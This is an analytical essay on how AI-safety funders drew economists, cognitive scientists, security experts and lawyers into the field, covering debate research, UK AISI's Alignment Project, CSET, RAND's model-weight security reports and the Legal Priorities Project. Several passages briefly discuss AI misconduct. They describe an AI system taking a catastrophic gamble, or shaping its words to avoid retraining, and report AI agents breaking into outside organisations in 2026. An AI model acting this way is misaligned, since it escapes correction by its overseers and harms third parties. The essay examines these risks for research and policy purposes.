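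Irving moved to Google DeepMind, where he and other theorists took up the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed a weakness in the original mathematics, which had assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially large number of steps. Under the new rules, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. Obfuscated arguments remained a difficulty because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for a machine may be impossibly long in a form people can judge, and natural ways of breaking it into smaller problems bring the hidden flaws back.

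Experiments with people continued elsewhere, this time with student debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a study that hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and they could support their claims with verified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Irving and Askell had worried that experts would make poor liars. Student debaters offered a simple solution because they were used to arguing whichever side they were given, though competitive debating was not among the disciplines on the 2019 list.

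### The Alignment Project

By 2025 Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with more than £15 million from backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and the UK government promised up to £5 million of Amazon's cloud computing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier.

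OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026 and helped bring the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen of the applications, compared with about one in eight in the Future of Life Institute's competition.

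UK AISI's call, *Our priority research areas*, starts with two general challenges: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. It then divides the subject into "discipline-specific questions" for fields including economics and game theory, cognitive science, and several branches of theoretical computer science, and advises readers to go straight to their own field.

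UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats the developer of an AI system as an employer and the system as an employee whose possible actions the employer only partly knows. One of its problems starts from a theorem that the economist Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. The theorem shows that an employer who knows only some of an employee's options, and wants the best guaranteed result whatever the others are, should pay a fixed share of what the employee produces.

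Suppose the employer offers the employee half the output as pay and knows of one action the employee could take, which produces output worth 100 and costs the employee 25 in effort. The employee gains 50 minus 25, or 25, from this action and will choose an unknown one only if the gain is at least as large. Pay for the unknown action must therefore average at least 25. Since pay is half of output, the employer also keeps at least 25 on average, whatever the employee's other options are.

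UK AISI points out that the theorem assumes no action can do the employer severe harm. An AI system might find an effortless action that brings in 200 nine times out of ten and loses 10,000 the tenth time. If its pay cannot fall below zero, its average pay is 90, so it would choose the gamble over the ordinary work. The employer would lose 910 on average. A developer could reduce the danger by restricting the system, for instance by cutting off its internet access, but this would also make the system less useful. The institute asks economists to find the best arrangement given this trade-off.

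Another of the economics problems is to find the assumptions under which debate fails if the debaters choose strategically which information to reveal. Economists have studied strategic disclosure for decades, but they usually assume that the speaker's aims are fixed. A developer can retrain an AI system after seeing what it says, and a system that is aware of this may choose its words to avoid being changed. The institute was therefore asking economists to alter a standard assumption of their models, which is more demanding than applying the models to a new example.

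The problems in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* are closer to those of 2019. Many involve a system that knows more about a task than the people rating its answers. One is whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to ratings in which people expressed more confidence. Suppose three people compare two computer programs. Two prefer the first and are each 55% sure, while the third prefers the second and is 95% sure. A majority vote picks the first program. But if the three judge independently and are right as often as their confidence implies, the second is better about 93% of the time.

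The calculation fails if the third person is simply overconfident. The institute therefore suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. A developer can measure this only on questions with known answers. Training could make the problem worse, since a system rewarded when raters confidently approve may learn to write in whatever way makes people feel sure. Other problems in the section include whether raters do better after talking to each other and how human auditors can stay alert when nearly everything they inspect is harmless.

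The cognitive science section also includes proposals for new debate experiments with people. One aim is to confirm the benefit of cross-examination, which more recent human experiments had not used. Another is to run a first test of prover-estimator debate, a set of rules that theorists devised in 2025 to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. The work that Barnes and Christiano had passed to theorists therefore returned to experimenters five years later. Under UK AISI's research plan, theorists, including game theorists, are to provide guarantees about how systems will behave, while cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers test whether those guarantees apply in practice.

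One of the three winning projects that the institute described in its announcement came from economists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT proposed to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and to study "memory design". Developers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets, which employers cannot do with human employees, and this may provide new ways to influence the system's behaviour. The other two were in machine learning. One came from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the fund's expert advisers. The other, at Stanford, aims to make the training of AI systems more predictable. The institute announced the grants only in February 2026, so most of the 60 projects have had little time to produce results.

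### Who set the questions

Both calls meet the first test, because the questions were in print before the payer approached the recruits. The question of whether people could judge debates had appeared in the 2018 papers, and the institute acknowledges that the 2019 paper inspired its list of problems on human error. Private conversations make the answer a little less certain. Before they published, Irving and Askell consulted Tetlock, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, among many others, as well as a workshop of social scientists at Stanford. Askell had also presented the argument at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018. A psychologist may well have suggested some of the seven questions, such as whether training improves judges, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already raised the basic doubt about whether people could judge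 debates.

Irving and Askell wrote the OpenAI call, in which they described themselves as lacking experience outside machine learning. The institute's call had more writers. Cecilia Wood posted UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), so Irving did not write the whole list, but his influence is still easy to see. The institute said some sections were more detailed because its staff and collaborators had worked on those subjects, and gave debate as an example. UK AISI lists seven expert advisers for the fund, including a psychologist, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, but nobody with a post in economics.

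Economists also shaped the economics questions through their earlier work. The section cites papers by Bergemann and Morris from 2005 and 2019 as sources of the tools it wants people to apply. The institute then funded Bergemann and Morris to apply them, much as the Future of Life Institute had cited Heather Roff's work on weapons before funding her to continue it. But memory design is not among the problems the institute listed. The nearest is a suggestion that imperfect recall could represent a system's uncertainty about whether it is in training. The economists may therefore have come up with the specific idea themselves, within a general topic the institute had set. However, shortlisted applicants revised their plans with the institute's staff, so the wording of the winning proposals is not entirely their own.

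It is harder to say whether the recruits would have done the work unpaid. Bergemann and Morris had studied incentives and information for two decades and would surely have continued, though perhaps without turning to the control of AI systems. The 800 applications show that many researchers were willing to do such work for money, but not how many had started before the money was available. OpenAI's debates took months of work by salaried researchers and paid contractors, and few academics would have run them for free when the main beneficiaries were a handful of AI developers.

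The fourth test is whether the recruits changed the payer's later questions. The OpenAI experiments did change the questions debate researchers asked over the following years, first in theoretical work and then in the British call. But this influence came mainly from people already working on AI. Christiano had helped to invent debate, and Barnes had come from DeepMind. Ouyang or one of the contractors may have been the kind of recruit the 2019 paper wanted, but the report on obfuscated arguments is by Barnes and Christiano.

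It is too early to apply the fourth test to the British grants, and there may be no second call to check for changes. In February 2026 the government expected to open another round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. Irving had meanwhile helped found a nonprofit called Resolution with members of the institute's alignment team. Resolution is relying on mathematical theory and on automating research. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, nearly five times the size of the whole Alignment Project, though $52 million of that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

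Irving still sees a need for social science. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, he, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that developers rely on human judgement at every stage of training and supervision, but that researchers have hardly examined how reliable that judgement is. The article lists five weaknesses in human supervision, including bias, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's own expertise, all three of which Irving and Askell had raised in 2019.

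## Security experts funded through think tanks

Open Philanthropy began looking for security experts a year before OpenAI advertised for social scientists. It wanted national security specialists who could advise governments about AI, and information security specialists who could stop hackers from stealing it. It found the national security specialists by funding a new think tank in Washington. Information security specialists were so hard to hire that Open Philanthropy's staff eventually urged people who already worried about catastrophe to retrain in the field.

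### A think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), about eight times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in its whole 2015 competition. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy reasoned that governments would probably face growing demands to act on AI, and that they would make better decisions with well-informed advice. It also thought that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race.

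The funder credited that argument to *Technology Roulette*, an earlier report by Richard Danzig, a security specialist and former US Secretary of the Navy. It had also paid for outreach about the report. The concern that CSET was meant to spread in Washington therefore came partly from within the security profession.

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. His doctorate was in applied economics, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). Open Philanthropy valued his standing with defence and intelligence officials. It also believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. The funder therefore favoured him partly for his views, by its own account. Selection for shared views is less obvious among the people Matheny hired. Of the seven founding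 colleagues Open Philanthropy describes, only Helen Toner had worked for the funder. The others included a China analyst from the CIA, a former military appeals judge and a former Pentagon official who had worked on cyber policy.

The grant left the research questions open. CSET was to follow technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, brief officials and train people for government jobs. A second funder, the Hewlett Foundation, was more specific. In November 2019 it gave $2 million for a programme on AI and cybersecurity. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists the programme's starting topics, including AI's use in cyberattacks and in defence, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations.

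Open Philanthropy had warned that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy granted CSET another $38.9 million. It had evidently come to value the institution as well as its founder, whom it also continued to back. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

### The security expert nobody could find

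In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for an information security expert to help the organisations it funded protect sensitive work on AI and biology. More than a year later it still had nobody. In June 2019 two members of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, described the problem in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a post on a web forum for effective altruists. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) They explained that good candidates could earn six or seven figures and manage large teams elsewhere. The job was also unusual, and the funder knew too little about the field to judge applicants well.

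They justified the work by arguing that as AI improved, states and other attackers would try to steal the leading developers' systems. A thief might then be the first to use a very powerful system, and might use it carelessly or maliciously. The threat of theft would also make races between developers worse, because a company that expects to lose its lead has a reason to hurry instead of spending longer on testing.

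Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote the post for people who already cared about catastrophic risks and might train in security at places like Google or the US National Security Agency. They expected these people to pay more attention to attacks by states than equally talented specialists without that interest would, and to find the unusual jobs more attractive. They guessed that there was work for three to 15 such people at the time, and thought it more likely than not that there would be work for over 25 within ten years.

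One reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder for him than hiring anyone else. He was told that the funder wanted someone closer to a chief security officer, who could think through unfamiliar threats with catastrophic risks in mind. Another reader had applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google because of the post, and was about to start. In April 2023 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose staff had discussed the idea with Zabel and Muehlhauser in 2019, made information security one of its recommended paths. Its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) refers readers to the 2019 post.

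People who followed this advice were worried about AI before they became security experts, but they would later look like experts who had become worried about AI. A count of security professionals in AI safety does not distinguish between the two groups, so it could easily overstate how many members of the profession had independently decided that the risk was serious.

### RAND's report on stolen AI models

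Matheny became president of RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks, in July 2022. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Another $10.5 million followed in October 2023, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Muehlhauser, who had investigated the Georgetown grant and co-written the careers post, recommended this gift as well. Five later or undated gifts, including $14 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity, bring the published total to $46 million, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

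In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they hold most of its value. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but anyone who stole its weights could have run it without the developer's restrictions for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

The funding statement in RAND (2024) credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. Open Philanthropy was a likely source, since it had recently paid for a research fund on technology and security. The report thanks Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, for help with editing, review or strategy. Matheny had co-written an interim version in 2023.

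Five of the six authors worked at RAND, led by Sella Nevo. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from the security firm Pattern Labs, which now calls itself Irregular. He is its chief executive, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The six authors interviewed 32 experts, 22 of whom specialised in security:

| Group interviewed | Number |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at leading AI companies | 8 |
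| Government information security specialists | 6 |
| Security experts from industry | 6 |
| Specialists in threats from insiders | 2 |
| Other senior staff at leading AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at such companies | 4 |

The authors identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and the experts helped to estimate which methods each class could use against an ordinary technology company. For example, probably only one or both of the two strongest classes could use eight of the methods. They also defined five security levels and listed the measures a company would need at each level to defend against the corresponding class of attacker.

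The main recommendation was to start investing in security immediately, because companies were on course to have far less protection than they would need against the most capable states. Other recommendations were to limit the ways staff and software can read the weights, use several layers of defence and take threats from companies' own employees seriously.

### Who first worried about theft

The Georgetown and RAND grants give opposite results on the first test, whether the question was in print before the funder approached the recruits. In the case of Georgetown's CSET, a security specialist had already published the question, while in RAND's case the funder's own staff had published the essential argument four years before the first gift and five years before the report.

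Security professionals had worried about theft from technology companies before 2019. RAND's examples include a break-in at Google, reported in 2010, in which the intruders had been able to alter source code. The authors drew on catalogues of attacks compiled by the US standards agency, Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, but decided against using MITRE's classification because their own goal was much narrower. Lahav told VentureBeat that some of the methods were "information security classics" and that others might be specific to AI weights.

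The funder's circle seems to have added the reason for treating the theft of an AI model as a possible catastrophe. Zabel and Muehlhauser described that view as common among people who had spent several years on AI alignment and strategy, and did not attribute it to security professionals. RAND likewise noted that discussions of commercial companies often left out top-priority operations by states. The published record supports the agenda-first account, but less decisively than the dates suggest, because the funder had been talking to candidates and senior security professionals since early 2018, and any of them could have influenced the argument before it was published.

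VentureBeat reported that people in the field disagree about how much harm leaked model weights would do and how tightly companies should restrict them, particularly supporters and opponents of models that anyone can download. RAND avoided that argument by limiting its report to models whose weights were worth protecting.

The recruits had considerable influence over the study's findings within its scope. They suggested methods of attack, commented on successive drafts of the estimates and argued about them in workshops. They agreed fairly closely about what ordinary hackers could do, but much less about the most capable states. They also largely agreed that insiders posed a serious threat, a useful correction to a discussion that had begun with hackers working for foreign governments.

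Many of these security experts would have protected AI models without a grant. The eight security specialists at AI companies were already employed to do so, and every developer has a commercial reason to keep its weights secret. However, no company gains much by writing its competitors a public standard that outsiders can use to judge a company's security, and RAND worried that a single security team's peculiar view of the threat could have consequences well beyond its own firm. Philanthropic money probably made more difference to publishing such a standard than to the underlying security work.

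### Two studies of biological attacks

RAND also wrote one of the two papers on biological weapons that Berger and Oehlsen cite to show that their grantees are free to disagree. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that the test conditions differed somewhat, and both papers' findings may be correct. Developing a pathogen is only part of an attack, so a model could help a novice with the biology without making an attack much more likely. RAND's finding of no substantial increase in risk also applies to a particular generation of models, so it may not hold for later ones.

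Even so, RAND had published a fairly reassuring finding on one of its donor's main fears, and the money continued. Open Philanthropy made several more gifts in 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025, again recommended by Muehlhauser. The terms of the gifts helped, because money that a think tank's president can spend as he likes is harder to withhold over one paper than a grant for a specific project. The paper and the continued funding are good evidence that RAND's researchers could report what they found. They are weaker evidence that the researchers were free to ignore AI and biology altogether, since Matheny, who distributed the money, already shared the funder's interest in both.

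### The dispute in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, said the organisation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The complaint was that the money steered politicians towards extreme future dangers.

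The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded. The institute said its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. This split is evidence against party bias, but fellows working for both parties could still share the same views on AI.

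A second Politico story, in December 2023, reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for the section that required developers of powerful models to report to the government. A letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), repeats the story's main claims. Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

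Cruz was not neutral, and most of his letter is about censorship. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. His most specific evidence concerns Jeff Alstott, a co-author of the report on model weights, who made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Cruz said all six appeared in the order issued about six weeks later. If so, RAND probably influenced the government, as RAND partly admitted, but Alstott may have reached his recommendations without a donor's help.

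Documents released in 2026 raised the same problem. While at the White House, Matheny had brought in Ben Buchanan of CSET to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly. The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated his views. Buchanan said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He had published a book on cybersecurity and relations between states in 2017, two years before CSET existed.

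The charge of secrecy is the weakest part of the case against Open Philanthropy. When it announced the Georgetown grant in 2019, it said it wanted policymakers to take the accidental and unintended effects of AI more seriously, and admitted the new centre might prompt harmful, premature regulation. The charge that it favours extreme risks is largely correct, as the funder acknowledges. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive and are typically sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. It is much harder to establish whether this displaced other concerns in Washington, because politicians had many reasons to pay attention to AI in the year after ChatGPT's release.

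Buchanan helped to design limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which were meant to slow its progress in AI. This is his best-known work in government, and it may also bear on the fourth test. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had warned that the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make AI more dangerous. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries". The two statements are compatible, but the emphasis had moved towards a concern that many national security specialists have always had.

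The specialists Open Philanthropy funded may have persuaded it of this. But Berger and Oehlsen link the growing importance of geopolitics to the release of ChatGPT and governments' response, and say they had expected military and economic competition all along. The change fits the feedback account, but an outside event could have caused it even without any recruits.

### The break-ins of 2026

RAND's 2024 report on theft left out the design of AI models, partly because engineers can memorise it and take it with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's work to this know-how, setting out 44 ways to steal it and another five security levels.

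RAND published the sequel on 20 July. On the same day, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the week before (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Both cases involved AI intruding on other organisations, whereas RAND had mostly been concerned with people trying to steal the AI.

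Zabel and Muehlhauser had already mentioned the automation of cyberattacks in 2019 as one of the first ways AI might transform the world, and Hewlett had paid CSET to study AI's offensive uses and accidents in cyber operations. But the break-ins gave companies a reason to act that no foundation could have given them. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a company moves an engineer into security work after such an incident, it does so more because of the incident than because of any grant, even if others had written about the risk seven years earlier.

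## Lawyers: the Legal Priorities Project and the Institute for Law and AI

The lawyers who founded the Legal Priorities Project came together through the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. They had the idea themselves and then looked for donors, whereas Open Philanthropy had tried to persuade people who worried about catastrophe to become security experts. The project later narrowed its work to AI and became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank with its main offices in Washington and Cambridge, England.

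The founders of the Legal Priorities Project had the idea for it in autumn 2018, according to their August 2020 announcement. They were Christoph Winter, a law professor in Mexico who was visiting Harvard; Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI; Eric Martínez of MIT; and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. By August 2020 they had raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of Effective Giving, which advises donors.

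Effective altruists had not been trying to recruit lawyers. In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) reports that the movement had advised law students to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. One interviewee summed up the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless". The founders therefore had to convince their own movement that lawyers could help.

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, observed 59 of the project's meetings and interviewed 53 people in and around it. His university paid for the study. He began as an outside observer but gradually joined the project's strategy discussions, and later spent a year there as a senior research fellow. The project counted his article among its papers for 2022. He is open about this, and about broadly agreeing with the people he studied. His account of how they worked is detailed and useful, but his praise for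 their open-mindedness deserves more caution.

### The 2021 research agenda

The founders and six co-authors published a research agenda in January 2021. Bliss describes a method borrowed from effective altruism, in which the lawyers considered any cause, not only problems that courts were already dealing with, and ranked causes by how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little attention it receives, and how feasible it is to reduce. *Legal priorities research* (Winter 2021) lists the resulting priorities as AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and "meta-research", which includes how legal scholars should choose their problems. Space governance and animal law were possible later subjects.

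The choice of AI and synthetic biology follows existing writing on long-term risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics, but only one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Lawyers starting from the case law would probably have put climate change first. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court had ordered the government, on human rights grounds, to cut emissions. The project did not add a chapter on extreme climate change to its agenda until 2022.

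The part on institutions draws more on law. Project researchers found that 81 national constitutions refer to future generations, and lawyers were already arguing about whether anyone could go to court on their behalf. The idea of setting priorities came partly from law and partly from effective altruism, which supplied a procedure for doing it. Legal scholars had complained for years that public interest lawyers rarely chose their causes systematically. A 2008 survey by Deborah Rhode found that only 14% of public interest law organisations used extensive formal procedures for making decisions.

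Some lawyers had also written about catastrophe in general on their own initiative. Richard Posner, a judge and one of the most cited American legal scholars, argued in a 2004 book that the legal profession was failing to address catastrophic risks because it lacked scientific and mathematical training. Cass Sunstein, also among the most cited, published a book on worst-case scenarios in 2007. According to Bliss, neither connected his work to the philosophers' writing on existential risk. Posner's book is good evidence that a lawyer could take up the subject without a grant from an AI safety funder. But one eminent lawyer's interest was apparently not enough to start a field, since the project's founders still found little legal research on existential risk sixteen years after the book came out.

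### Insiders with law degrees

Most of the project's staff had worked on long-term risk or belonged to effective altruism before they took up legal work on AI. The project had four founders, and four more people joined its staff in 2022, according to the Legal Priorities Project's annual report for that year and the founders' announcement. At least five of the eight had this background: the four founders and Matthijs Maas, who had already written about military AI as a source of global catastrophe. José Jaime Villalobos had come through the project's own summer fellowship the year before. The other two, Laurens Prins and Mackenzie Arnold, may have been newcomers. Of the project's five directors at the end of 2022, two worked at OpenAI and one at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy.

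By contrast, 85% of the 473 people who applied for the project's one-week summer institute in Oxford in 2022 had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major moral priority. The project admitted 35 of them, but it rarely hired such outsiders. It advertised three posts that year and filled one. The main bottleneck, according to the report, was a shortage of senior legal researchers already familiar with longtermism or existential risk. Many of the applicants were highly qualified, but most were too new to the project's priorities.

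This hiring preference selects for shared views, and the project was unusually frank about it. Bliss was struck by how often staff argued about whether existential risk mattered at all, and he thought they questioned assumptions more than academics do. One interviewee told him that anyone who proved AI was not a big risk "would be celebrated". That may be true, but an organisation that prefers to hire people familiar with its priorities has fewer staff who are likely to try to prove this.

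Insiders like O'Keefe brought the movement's questions to the legal profession, so the newcomer-first account does not fit them. The agenda-first account also fits poorly, because no funder had advertised for someone to answer a legal question. O'Keefe and his colleagues chose the questions, then persuaded donors to fund the work. A count of lawyers working on AI risk would therefore be misleading in the same way as a count of security experts.

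The project did recruit some established academics, mostly with prizes and events. In 2022 it ran a writing competition on how regulators should weigh catastrophic risks in cost-benefit analysis, with prizes from $2,500 to $30,000. Outside judges read anonymized entries. The first prize went to Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former summer fellow, and second prizes went to Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established law professors. The project chose the topic, but cost-benefit analysis has long been a subject of American administrative law, so the professors could take part without moving far from their usual work.

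Contact with the project changed some people's work only slightly. A doctoral student who attended its 2022 conference in Hamburg reported having almost finished the thesis by then, and so added the new ideas to the introduction, some of the chapters and the footnotes. Bliss describes a larger change among about 60 law students who took an eleven-week course in Nairobi. Some of them at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty and hunger around them. By the end, according to the organiser's own survey, the students rated people in the far future as the group deserving most concern.

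### Obeying the law, and paying for disasters

O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that developers should design AI systems to obey the law. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win a contract, and the cheapest way is to bribe an official. An agent designed only to do what its owner wants might pay the bribe, while one designed to follow the law would refuse. AI safety researchers had long asked whose wishes a powerful system should serve. The lawyers pointed to existing law as a set of limits on what any owner may ask for. A developer would still have to decide which country's law applies and what to do when the law is unclear.

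LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* presents "Law-Following AI" as one of the institute's own concepts. O'Keefe, now the institute's director of research, previously led a policy team at OpenAI, so both an AI company and the institute's donors have paid his salary. He and the broader question he wrote about both came from inside the field.

Gabriel Weil of Touro University came to AI risk from outside the field. He had worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Gabriel Weil*, and taught tort law. Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, but it is weak against the worst disasters because nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil suggests that it might still be useful, for example by charging companies more for the smaller accidents that courts can deal with.

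Suppose releasing an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, far more than its developer could pay. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can largely ignore it. If the same fault also has a one in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. Before release, the developer would then face an expected extra cost of $100 million, which would give it good reason to spend money on safety. This works only if the developer could pay the damages or has insurance, and if the court can estimate the odds. Some of the advocates Bliss interviewed doubted that judges had enough quantitative training for such reasoning.

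Open Philanthropy's *Touro College University System AI Governance Legal Research* records a grant of $19,783 for Weil's work. It paid for a research assistant, travel and other expenses (Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*). A grant that size can help a professor pursue an idea, but it probably wasn't why he became interested in it. Liability for harm by AI was already on the field's agenda. The Future of Life Institute had listed it in 2015 and funded Peter Asaro to study it, and the participants in Bliss's study had discussed suing AI companies. Weil used tools from his own discipline to apply the question to catastrophes, and on the published evidence he is a better example than O'Keefe of a newcomer adding something. He soon became part of the field himself, as a senior fellow of LawAI and, from January 2025, a board member of a lobbying group, according to the Center for AI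 Policy's *Gabriel Weil*.

### The turn to AI

In 2021 the Legal Priorities Project's staff concentrated on engineered pandemics, because they thought lawsuits might stop unsafe laboratory work and that lawyers could do less about AI. Bliss writes that they moved to AI as new opportunities for legal and political action appeared. The move began in 2022, when the project hired Maas to work on law and AI, before ChatGPT was released that November. The political attention that followed the release probably made the decision easier.

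Donors may have encouraged the change, though the early funding left the project considerable freedom. Open Philanthropy gave $170,000 in general support, which the project could spend as it chose. By the end of 2022 the project had applied for 14 grants and received all or part of 13, with the last still pending. An Effective Altruism Forum page on the project lists grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed before he was convicted of fraud.

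The later money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a summary of American tax filings, shows nearly $5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on gifts from donors who can remain anonymous. The Trust also gave the project $34,000 in 2023, the same amount that Open Philanthropy's *Legal Priorities Project Litigation Research* lists for a study of possible lawsuits in South Asia. Some of Open Philanthropy's money seems to have come through the Trust, but the matching amounts do not show who gave the nearly $5 million.

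The fellowships narrowed their focus as the organisation did. As a fellow in 2021, Phillips-Robins studied how American democracy could represent people not yet born. In 2024 Open Philanthropy paid $75,000 towards a summer fellowship expressly about law and the risks of advanced AI. LawAI now recruits students, academics, officials and people from industry for its Seasonal Research Fellowships. Its teams work on current American AI policy, on how the EU should enforce its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, and on longer-term ideas such as law-following AI. Most of these subjects would be familiar to specialists in technology regulation, even those who don't know about longtermism.

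### Effects on funders and statutes

On the first of the four tests, the danger was in print long before the project's founders approached anyone. Nick Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Many of the specific legal questions had not yet been published, and the founders and their co-authors worded those themselves, as the newcomer-first account predicts on the second test. On the third, the founders would probably have done some of the work unpaid, since their student group did not need a grant to start. Farber and Livermore would presumably have kept writing about regulation even without a prize for applying it to human extinction.

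The lawyers deserve some credit on the fourth test. Effective altruists stopped treating law mainly as a way to earn money for charity, and Open Philanthropy began to pay for legal research. It gave $846,265 towards building an academic field of AI law (Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy AI Law Field Building*). Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem* records $2,725,000 for Noam Kolt's laboratory, which studies AI governance and "legal alignment", the use of law to guide how AI systems behave. Kolt had been affiliated with the Legal Priorities Project since 2022. But he won the grant through a request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI, a topic broad enough to cover his work even if no lawyer had changed the funder's mind. Open Philanthropy also gave $74,132 for a test of language models on legal tasks (Open Philanthropy's *University of Minnesota*).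 The seven grants mentioned here total about $3.9 million, roughly 4% of what Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's CSET.

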